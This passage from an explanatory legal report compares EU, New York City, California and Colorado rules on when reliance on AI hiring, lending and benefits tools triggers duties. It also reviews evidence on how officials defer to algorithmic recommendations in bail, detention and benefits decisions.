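The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adopts part of this view. Its Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. An AI system intended for one of these uses is "high-risk" unless it qualifies for an exemption. Both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system have duties. The provider must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make sure it is accurate enough for its purpose.

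Many of the listed uses involve tools that only help a person to decide. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) therefore start from a system's intended purpose. Human involvement cannot change that purpose, so a provider cannot escape the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". For example, a tool that ranks applicants for recruiters is high-risk even if they may review or override the ranking, because the ranking is still a primary input to the decision. A hiring tool need only "appreciably" influence the process to be high-risk, and scoring applicants normally does. The tool that gave an applicant 41 would probably be high-risk in all five positions described earlier, including as a note in the file.

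The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of this material contradicts it. If a company sells a general AI assistant for almost any office task, the European Commission would count high-risk uses among the assistant's intended purposes unless the company clearly and consistently excludes them. An employer that turns such an assistant into a tool for ranking applicants, against the provider's instructions, may take on the provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when this happens.

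The classification guidelines were due in February 2026, but the European Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. According to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not done so by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

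### The exemption for tools with little influence

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The system must meet one of four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission, which wants authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly.

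| What the system is intended to do | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Check a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Label documents as "useful" or "less useful" for the assessment |
| Improve the result of a completed human activity | Flag contradictions in a finished decision | Produce a substantially different decision |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Report that a completed eligibility check differs from earlier ones | Infer criteria from earlier decisions and propose a new assessment |
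| Prepare for an assessment | Give an official the legal provisions relevant to a decision | Recommend how to decide the case |

The exemption takes its main idea from the influence view but applies it differently. In the SCHUFA case, the court looked at how often banks refused people with low scores. Under Article 6(3), the provider considers, before selling the system, what kind of task it will perform, and so does not need data on how often people follow its output. Human involvement can help show that a task meets one of the exemption's conditions, for example when an official completes an assessment before the system checks it.

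A system that meets one of the conditions qualifies for the exemption even if it still carries some risk. But a provider whose ranking tool meets none of them apparently can't claim the exemption by arguing that the tool has too little influence to matter. Data Protection Report also reads the Commission as allowing no general exemption for low-risk systems.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work, reliability or health. Merely sorting people by age or height does not necessarily count. The rule protects staff as well as applicants, so a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Since almost any tool that scores people profiles them, the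 exemption is mostly useful for tools that handle documents.

The provider assesses its own system. Before selling it, the provider must document:

- the system's intended purpose;
- why it falls within Annex III;
- which of the four conditions it meets, and why;
- why it does not profile anyone.

The provider must also register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this requirement, but it still appears in the May guidelines, which the Commission published after negotiators had agreed the amendments to the act. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they see the provider's assessment only if they demand it, so it matters that others can check the register. An employer or journalist who sees that a provider has claimed the exemption for a product advertised as "finding your best candidates"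 would have good reason to complain.

### A tool that tidies files and a tool that ranks applicants

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applications is choosing between two tools. One reads each CV, puts the applicant's qualifications, jobs and dates into standard fields, and stores them in a database that recruiters can search. The other compares each CV with the job description and lists the applicants from best to worst. The European Commission treats the first type of tool as exempt and the second as high-risk. (It calls the first a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. The slip probably doesn't matter, since a tool can meet both.)

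With the first tool, a recruiter who wants someone with five years' experience has to choose that criterion and search for it. An applicant who asks why they were left out can get an answer from the recruiter. With the second, the tool has already set how much five years' experience counts compared with, say, a relevant degree, and the recruiter may not know how. The recruiter can reject the ranking, but it has already affected which applications they are likely to open.

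The first tool can still keep people from getting jobs. If it misreads the dates on 2% of CVs, 20 of the 1,000 applicants may not appear in searches they qualify for, and the recruiter would have no reason to look for them. People with foreign qualifications or unusual careers might be affected most, because their CVs are harder to fit into standard fields. The exemption therefore depends more on the kind of task than on the harm mistakes can do, and a sensible employer would check a sample of the tidied files even though the AI Act would not require this.

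A small change could also end the exemption. If the provider adds a button that sorts search results by "best match", the tool starts to evaluate applicants. The provider cannot avoid this by selling the filing and the sorting as two products that work together, because the Commission would assess them as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence decisions about individuals. It applies the same principle to AI agents that carry out linked steps of a task.

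### Oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Human oversight is one of the duties for a high-risk system, so it doesn't reduce them. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

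Under Article 26, an employer that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights. Before using the system on its own workers, the employer must tell them and their representatives.

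Baum and Laux point out that this requirement differs from the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, which many lawyers read as requiring a person without whom there would be no decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires somebody who is prepared and able to correct a process that runs without them. That person generally doesn't have to look at every case, although for remote biometric identification two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. A trained manager who monitors the automatic rejections might therefore satisfy Article 14 even if nobody reads the rejected applications, but the employer would still need one of Article 22's exceptions to send the rejections.

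The same person can hold both roles, and Baum and Laux regard this as a design problem. A recruiter who uses scores to decide applications may also have to notice if the scoring goes wrong. After months of relying on the scores, the recruiter is poorly placed to question them. Some faults also don't show in individual cases. If the tool gives everyone with a career break ten points too few, each score may look reasonable, and only someone who compares hundreds of them will see the pattern. An employer could have someone who doesn't decide applications check the scoring.

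The act adopts only part of Green's proposal. Providers must build systems that people can oversee, and deployers must appoint suitable people, but neither article expressly requires deployers to show before use that those people correct more mistakes than they make. Private employers don't need the public's approval either. Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out an impact assessment before using a system.

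### The move to December 2027

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of 8 July postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), published by the law firm Lewis Silkin on 27 July. For AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

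Lawmakers justified the delay by citing late technical standards, guidance and national authorities, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU companies were among those who had lobbied for a two-year pause.

Some systems will have even longer to comply, because under Article 111 the duties apply to a system already on the market before the cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, as the European Commission notes. A private employer could therefore keep using an old ranking tool for years without these duties, while an employer that buys a better one in 2028 has to meet them. This is a common way to introduce product rules, but it fits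 badly with the principle that duties should depend on what people stand to lose.

### Cost, breadth and the incentive to keep people involved

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that compliance will cost between €23,850 and €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The burden depends on how widely a system is used. A provider that sells a tool to 200 employers could recover the higher figure by charging each about €200. An employer that builds its own tool for 1,000 applications would pay about €40 per application, and might reasonably go back to reading CVs. Supporters of the act can reply that an employer that cannot afford to test a tool should not use it to decide who gets a job. That reply is fair if recruiters would do at least as well without the tool, but weaker if they would do worse, because the cost would then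 stop employers from using a better method.

The high-risk category can also seem too broad. Suppose a recruiter reads every application, makes a provisional decision, and only then checks the score for anything they missed. This tool has little influence and may do some good, but because it profiles applicants, it is classed as high-risk, just like one that sends automatic rejections. The best reply is that a provider, like a credit agency, can't know how each customer will use its scores. A rule based on purpose still applies if the careful recruiter leaves and the employer starts rejecting everyone who scores below 60. This reply is less persuasive for the employer's duties, since the employer knows how it uses the score.

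In other respects the category is too narrow for people who think duties should depend on the stakes. Annex III is an exhaustive list, and private renting is not on it. A landlord's tool for ranking tenants therefore seems to be high-risk only if it evaluates their creditworthiness, although the applicants may badly need the home. The act also covers only AI. A simpler program that applies rules written by officials may fall outside the act, even if it stops someone's benefits without any human review.

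The most serious objection is that employers will stop involving people. If an employer has the same duties with or without a recruiter, it can save money by having nobody read the rejected applications. In the EU, the GDPR mostly resolves this problem. An employer that removes the recruiter has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR as well as the AI Act, so it still has a reason to keep a person in the process. The fourth view therefore works best alongside the first, and a country that adopted it alone would need to give employers another reason to keep their reviewers.

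Supporters can also reply that the incentive rewards five-second reviews too, unless a court or regulator finds out. Lawmakers could instead reward review that works. They might, for example, let an employer audit its tool less often if it could show, with a test like the one on the 500 old cases, that its recruiters corrected more errors than they introduced. Large employers and benefits agencies could probably produce this evidence, but a company that hires three people a year could not, even if it read every application carefully.

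## How American laws define enough reliance on a tool

The four views differ first on how much reliance on a tool should trigger duties. The EU's Court of Justice set no figure in the SCHUFA case, but lawmakers in New York City, California and Colorado have tried to write the threshold into law so that an employer can tell from the definition whether it covers a tool. Their definitions lead to quite different results for the same score of 41.

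### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, restricts "automated employment decision tools" in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and give candidates ten business days' notice. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. In one official example, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives Black applicants an "impact ratio" of 0.84. The employer must publish the ratio, but the city's rule sets no minimum for it. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, points out that the audits measure only bias by sex and race.

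The law covers software whose output serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", in the wording quoted by Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. "Substantially assist" could easily include a ranking that a recruiter is free to ignore. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the phrase much more narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it uses the output in one of three ways:

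- it relies on the output alone, "with no other factors considered";
- it gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- it uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

This test works fairly well for early screening. In one of the rule's examples, an employer uses a tool only to screen CVs and schedule interviews, and the tool needs an audit even though it does not make the final choice. A tool with a cut-off that hides 700 applications from the recruiter would therefore need an audit too.

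The test works badly once an employer combines several criteria. If an employer gives an interview 40% of the weight and the scores from two tools 30% each, software accounts for 60% of the result, but neither tool needs an audit because neither outweighs the interview. Most recruiters probably don't use numerical weights. Their employer can say that the recruiters considered everything and gave the score no special importance, and an outsider would struggle to show otherwise.

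The rule also leaves out simple formulas, because it covers only software in which a computer helps choose the inputs and their weights. If an employer's staff decide that each year of experience earns five points, the rule doesn't cover a program that adds up the points, even if the program rejects applicants automatically.

### How few employers published an audit

Each employer decides for itself whether Local Law 144 covers its tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion" and counts only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Researchers who checked 267 employers found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024 and found them for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

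Few employers published an audit, but these figures don't show how many of the others thought the law did not cover them. An employer without a published audit might use no tool, might use one in a way that the rule leaves out, or might be breaking the law. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that some employers claimed their tools fell outside the definition. Others stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The researchers whom Consumer Reports describes also suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable audits. A lawyer might advise a company that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing an audit that could support a discrimination lawsuit.

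Weak enforcement makes it hard to tell which explanation matters most. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one compliance problem among 32 companies, but state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same group (AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*). DCWP has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Better enforcement should catch employers who break the rule, but it won't affect those that give a score slightly less weight than an interview.

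### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output "to make a decision without human involvement". A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

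A five-second check should fail this test, as it would under European and UK guidance. But the definition doesn't specify how long a review must take or how often the reviewer must disagree with the tool. If a recruiter reads every application and still follows the score 98% of the time, the rules on automated decisions don't apply.

Businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply with California's rules on it from 1 January 2027 (CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). They must tell people about the technology before using it and, unless an exception applies, let them opt out (JD Supra's *California’s 2026 CCPA Regulations*). People can also ask how the technology works and what it concluded about them. One exception to the opt-out concerns hiring, so some applicants will learn about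 an automatic rejection without having been able to opt out. The rules don't apply to government bodies.

The CPPA's draft of November 2024 also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision. An early draft gave the example of a manager who uses a spreadsheet analysis to decide whom to promote, according to the National Law Review. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the proposed rules conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency explains that it narrowed the definition after such comments to simplify compliance and match other jurisdictions more closely, and that it may revisit the definition.

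### SB 947 and the difference between sole and primary reliance

California's SB 947 applies to discipline and dismissal, not to hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text separates two degrees of reliance (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer may not "rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

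Corroboration requires the reviewer to find support for the decision, not just to have the authority to disagree with it. That support could come from personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses, for example, but the act also lets the reviewer use the data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker whose scanner recorded nothing for three hours. A reviewer who opens the scanner log will find the same three-hour gap, even if the scanner had a flat battery. A supervisor who saw the worker that day could have corrected the mistake. An employer that wants its reviews to catch errors should look for evidence from another source, although the act does not require this.

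The act does not define "primarily", so a manager who considers a score, a supervisor's report and an attendance record might claim to have relied primarily on none of them. The burden of proof makes this claim harder to sustain, because once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam appeal court put a similar burden on Uber. But an employer that privately decides it did not primarily rely on the system will send no notice, so the employee may never learn that there is anything to challenge.

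The bill weakened as it moved through the legislature. The earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) protected "workers", covered deactivation as well as dismissal, and at one stage let workers sue for damages. The final act protects "employees", a term that probably excludes many drivers whom platforms treat as independent contractors. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

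The state's union federation sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, called SB 947 and three related laws a beginning that would "ensure human oversight over this technology" (*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, 2026). Annette Bernhardt, a researcher at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, told Merchant that employers had been using electronic monitoring and algorithmic management with "literally no rules of the road" (*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026).

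Employers' lawyers disagree, and CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says the bill would add significant obligations to existing regulations. The cost argument seems weaker for firing than for hiring, since an employer dismisses far fewer people than it rejects, and a careful manager would look for supporting evidence anyway. Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2025, partly because it required employers to notify workers before using such a system. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* (2026) explains that the new bill requires notice only afterwards, which is an important concession to business.

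### Colorado's replacement for its 2024 act

Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)).

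The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when a tool's output "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan, a home or public benefits. The output must be "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and it must affect the outcome by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise changing how someone decides. This is the broadest of the American tests for hiring. The score of 41 would probably count whenever a recruiter seriously considers it before deciding.

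The two conditions could still cause disputes. If a recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway, the employer might argue that the score did not affect the outcome. The act makes that argument risky by listing scoring and ranking as ways of affecting an outcome. The state's attorney general may issue rules on the definition, including presumptions and objective indicators. These would help employers who cannot tell how much their recruiters rely on a score.

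An employer must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. A rejected applicant can have incorrect data corrected and can request a meaningful human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, consider the relevant primary evidence and "not default to the system output".

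These rights do not depend on whether the tool advised or decided, so Colorado avoids much of the gap that European law leaves when a tool only advised. The phrase "commercially reasonable" could weaken the right to a review, because an employer might say it can't afford the reviews. That excuse would not be very convincing if only 35 of 700 rejected applicants asked for one.

Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) calls the new act narrower because it no longer treats every AI-related business tool as high-risk. But the act reduces duties more obviously than it reduces the range of decisions covered. It drops impact assessments, risk management programmes and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The act followed several years of negotiations between advocates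 of stronger consumer protection and critics who feared high costs. Many in the technology industry had warned that the 2024 act would drive companies away from Colorado (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*).

### The five positions under each test

The table shows how each definition applies to the five positions of the score in the job example. SB 947 does not cover hiring, so its column uses a hypothetical case in which the employer used the same kind of score to dismiss existing staff.

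| Position of the score | New York City | California privacy rules | Colorado | SB 947 (dismissal only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note in the file | Not covered unless the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules the recruiter | Not covered if the recruiter understands the score and considers the whole application | Covered if the score is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | No corroboration needed unless the manager relies primarily on the score |
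| A ranking the recruiter may ignore | Probably covered if rank alone determines which applications the recruiter opens | Probably covered for applications that nobody opens | Covered if the ranking affects whom the recruiter considers | Allowed with corroboration; banned if the ranking alone decides |
| A cut-off that hides low scorers | Covered | Covered for the 700 hidden applications | Covered | Banned if the employer dismisses people whose files stay hidden |
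| A default that stands unless the recruiter writes reasons | Covered if nobody considers anything else; uncertain if the recruiter reads the application | Covered if the recruiter does nothing; not covered after a proper review | Covered | Banned if nobody acts; allowed if a person corroborates the decision |
| An automatic rejection email | Covered | Covered | Covered | Banned |

The laws give the same result for the automatic email and differ most on the note. In New York City and California, whether the ranking and the default involve enough reliance depends on what the recruiter did with each application, which an employer may not have recorded. In Colorado, the employer can usually tell from how it set up the process.

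### What narrow and broad tests encourage

A narrow test gives an employer an incentive to add a person to the process, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. According to an article in the National Law Review, businesses in California can use these technologies without the "burdensome compliance activities" if humans are sufficiently involved. If an employer there stopped sending 700 automatic rejections and had a recruiter read the applications instead, the work would cost about $1,900 at four minutes each and $40 an hour. Applicants would probably gain more from a proper reading than from a notice. But a recruiter who spent ten seconds on each application would cost only about $80, and the employer would be the first to judge whether that counts as review.

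A broad test can cover ordinary software. Colorado's definition of automated decision-making technology does not require AI, so it could include a program that awards five points for each year of experience. It might also include a filing system that sorts applicants by their distance from the office, if recruiters start at the top of the list. Legislators tried to limit the definition by excluding calculators, databases and spell-checkers. They also excluded spreadsheets that "require human analysis" and do not use machine learning or large language models. It is unclear whether a spreadsheet that adds up points and sorts the applicants still requires human analysis.

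Exclusions also create gaps. Colorado's law excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. Yet if a language model reduces each CV to 100 words and omits an applicant's most relevant job, a recruiter who reads only the summaries may reject that applicant because of the omission. New York City's rule would probably not cover this tool either, because it applies to scores, tags, recommendations and rankings.

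How broad the definition should be also depends on the duties it triggers. New York City requires a separate audit of each tool, which is a lot to ask of an employer that barely uses the tool's score. Colorado mainly requires notices, explanations and reviews on request, and an employer can give the first notice by posting it prominently. These lighter duties make a broad threshold much easier to defend. Colorado's choice seems better for an applicant who wants to know why they were rejected, but it does less to find a biased tool before anyone uses it.

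### Federal pressure on state laws

In a December 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump criticised Colorado's 2024 act as "excessive State regulation" and told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In April 2026 a large AI developer, identified by Davis Wright Tremaine as x.AI, sued to have the act declared unconstitutional, and the Justice Department intervened on the developer's side, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state's attorney general then confirmed he would not enforce the 2024 act while its replacement was pending.

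An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so opponents still need a court or Congress to override one. The replacement removed many of the duties that companies had opposed, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the x.AI lawsuit, which was still pending, could delay the new act beyond 1 January 2027.

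## How advice comes to settle the outcome in practice

An organisation can usually say who signs its decisions and how often that person departs from a tool's recommendation. Most legal tests of reliance, however, depend on what that person would have decided without the tool, which neither fact shows.

### How many outcomes a tool changed

Suppose a benefits office uses a tool that recommends refusing 200 claims. The reviewers refuse 190 and approve 10, so the override rate is 5%. Reviewers who had not seen the recommendations would have refused only 120 of the same claims. The tool therefore changed 70 outcomes, more than a third of the 190 refusals.

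The figure of 70 is a net change. Without the tool, the reviewers might have refused some of the 10 claims they approved, perhaps because they would have examined the claims less closely. If they would have refused all 10, the tool turned 80 approvals into refusals and 10 refusals into approvals.

The override rate reveals none of this. The table compares the first office with two others whose tools also recommend refusing 200 claims.

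| Office | Refusals by reviewers who saw the output | Override rate | Refusals by reviewers who did not see it | Net outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 190 | 5% | 120 | 70 |
| Second | 190 | 5% | 188 | 2 |
| Third | 120 | 40% | 40 | 80 |

The second office's reviewers agree with the tool because they would have reached nearly the same results without it. The tool has tripled the number of refusals at the third office, even though the reviewers there appear independent because they reject two in five of its recommendations.

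Totals can mislead too. Suppose the first office's reviewers refuse 16 of the 800 claims that the tool recommends approving, but would have refused 56 of them without it. The office then refuses 206 claims in all, only 30 more than the 176 it would have refused without the tool, although at least 110 claimants get a different result.

### Finding out what reviewers would have done

The office cannot look up the figure of 120 in its records, but it can estimate it through blind review, in which reviewers decide a random sample of files with the output removed. If they receive 50 of the 200 files and refuse 30, the best estimate for all 200 is 120 refusals. With such a small sample, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 95 to 145, so the tool may have changed anywhere from 45 to 95 outcomes. The blind reviewers also need the same workload as their colleagues. If they get 20 minutes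 for each file and everyone else gets five, the comparison will partly measure the effect of the extra time.

Random assignment can measure a tool's influence on live cases. The tool scores every claim, but the office shows reviewers the output for only a randomly chosen half. If each half contains about 100 claims that the tool would refuse, and reviewers refuse 95 of them when they see the output and 60 when they don't, then showing the output led to about 35 more refusals. Reviewers know that every decision counts, whereas decisions in a blind review exercise may not. One objection is that chance then affects how the office treats people, though the practice is easier to defend while nobody knows which half is better off. Reviewers who have used the tool for months may also have learned to imitate it, in which case the comparison will understate its influence.

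Neither method shows whether the changed outcomes were better. The 70 extra refusals might all have gone to people who were not entitled to the benefit, and the office would have to check the facts of those claims to find out.

Researchers who study real offices can seldom run such tests, so much of the best field evidence comes from technical faults and sudden policy changes, which they can treat as rough experiments.

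### What it costs to disagree

The extra work of disagreeing with a default matters more as caseloads rise. Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes to accept a recommendation and 30 to reject one, because a rejection requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer with 40 claims has time to reject ten recommendations. With 60 claims, the reviewer can reject five, and with 75, only one. Raising the daily target from 40 claims to 75 therefore cuts the highest possible override rate from 25% to about 1%, even if no one tells reviewers to follow the tool.

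From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland entered answers to 24 questions into a program that assigned each unemployed person to one of three profiles. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, while those in profile III could not join the regular employment programmes. Caseworkers formally made the final choice but had to justify it only if it differed from the program's, and they changed fewer than 4% of profiles.

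AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in an official evaluation 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. A job centre can dislike profiling and still think most individual profiles are correct, so these figures don't prove that caseworkers suppressed their disagreement. But HIIG, a Berlin research institute, notes that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. Some caseworkers instead influenced the result by adjusting the answers they entered. A caseworker who did this to get someone into profile II had in effect overruled the program, but the records would show that the caseworker had agreed with it.

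The ministry that designed the system had more influence than the caseworkers. It set the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into profile II and 20% into each of the others. In 2015 it changed these shares to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than a tenth of unemployed people, well over twice the share of profiles that caseworkers changed. Nobody ran a comparison without profiling, so it is unclear how many people would have received different help without it.

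A rule that requires staff to give reasons only when they depart from a tool's advice can come from a sensible wish to keep good records. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a tool that recommends whether to detain people during their immigration cases. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that ICE released 3% of the people whom the tool recommended detaining. Government inspectors found that staff had not sufficiently justified the release in 71% of sampled cases. Their report, *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, recommended a policy for documenting officers' reasons, "especially when deviating" from the tool. Such a policy makes releases easier to audit, but it also makes detention the option with less paperwork. An agency could avoid this by requiring a short reason for every decision.

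Targets can reward agreement more directly, for example if a manager counts each override as a possible error. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied consumer lending in Germany through 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. They concluded that bonuses and promotion rules can affect how loan staff decide. Staff whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than staff whose bonus depends on how much they lend. The interviews describe these pressures well, but the researchers did not measure how often staff overrode the system.

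### Who takes the blame for a mistake

The most detailed evidence on blame comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. After an arrest, a court officer telephoned a judge, described the case and could mention whether a points-based tool rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk for missing court or being arrested again. The judge then decided in a few minutes whether to require money for release. From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but the tool calculated the ratings as before.

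Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined about 131,000 of these cases from March 2011 to June 2013. High-risk defendants served as a comparison group because the law made no recommendation about them. Decisions not to require money rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, so part of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

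Most of these judges already knew the rating, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright argues that it reduced the blame they could expect if a release went wrong. Suppose a judge sees a 20% chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and counts the harm to their own reputation as 10 units if that happens. Release without requiring money then has an expected harm of 2 units. If requiring money has an expected harm of 1.5, because the defendant may stay in jail, the judge requires money. Once the judge can point to a recommendation from the state, the harm to their reputation might fall to 6 units and the expected harm of release to 1.2. The judge then releases the defendant without requiring money, even though they still see a 20% risk.

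The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others, such as that some judges simply wanted to do what the legislature asked. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) provides further support for the first explanation. Judges who faced competitive elections were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often doesn't seem to have improved the decisions much.

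Blame may also explain why some officials follow a tool's advice in only one direction. Before 2017, ICE's tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. According to Hausman, officers overrode its release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode its detention recommendations. An officer can expect questions if someone they released commits a crime, but few people would learn that a detained person had been harmless.

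In 2017 ICE changed its risk assessment tool so that it never recommended release. Hausman found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that releases then fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's advice. Albright points out that ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the release recommendation may not explain the whole drop. Even so, an override rate that combined recommendations to release and to detain would have hidden the pattern, so agencies should calculate the rate separately for recommendations that help people and those that harm them.

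Sometimes an official uses a score to defend a decision they would have made anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, who cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions while facing heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. In such a court, the written reasons might mention the score constantly even though it changed few outcomes. Randomly assigning which cases come with a score could reveal this, because the judges would decide much the same way without it.

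### What the reviewer gets to see

A reviewer may also follow a tool because it uses information that they lack. Suppose a bank's tool rates an applicant as high risk after analysing three years of transactions, while the loan officer sees only recent payslips, which look good. The officer cannot tell whether the rating is wrong or reflects something the payslips don't show. Even a conscientious officer can then reasonably agree with the tool, but their review adds little protection.

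People also find it hard to question a system they misunderstand. Züger and colleagues found that some bank staff called their system AI and overestimated what it could do, although managers described it as a set of fixed rules. This matters because a fixed rule can use only the facts that somebody has entered. One of the experts complained that online application forms had no free text field, so customers could not explain unusual circumstances.

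When a tool filters out a case, the reviewer doesn't see it. The UK's ICO published a study of recruitment tools in 2026, based on evidence from more than 30 employers. Most of the tools worked early in the process, before applicants had any direct contact with a person. Employers mainly used them where they expected many applications, or for graduates and other applicants with little experience. One example is a company that receives about 10,000 applications each year for 100 apprentice and graduate positions.

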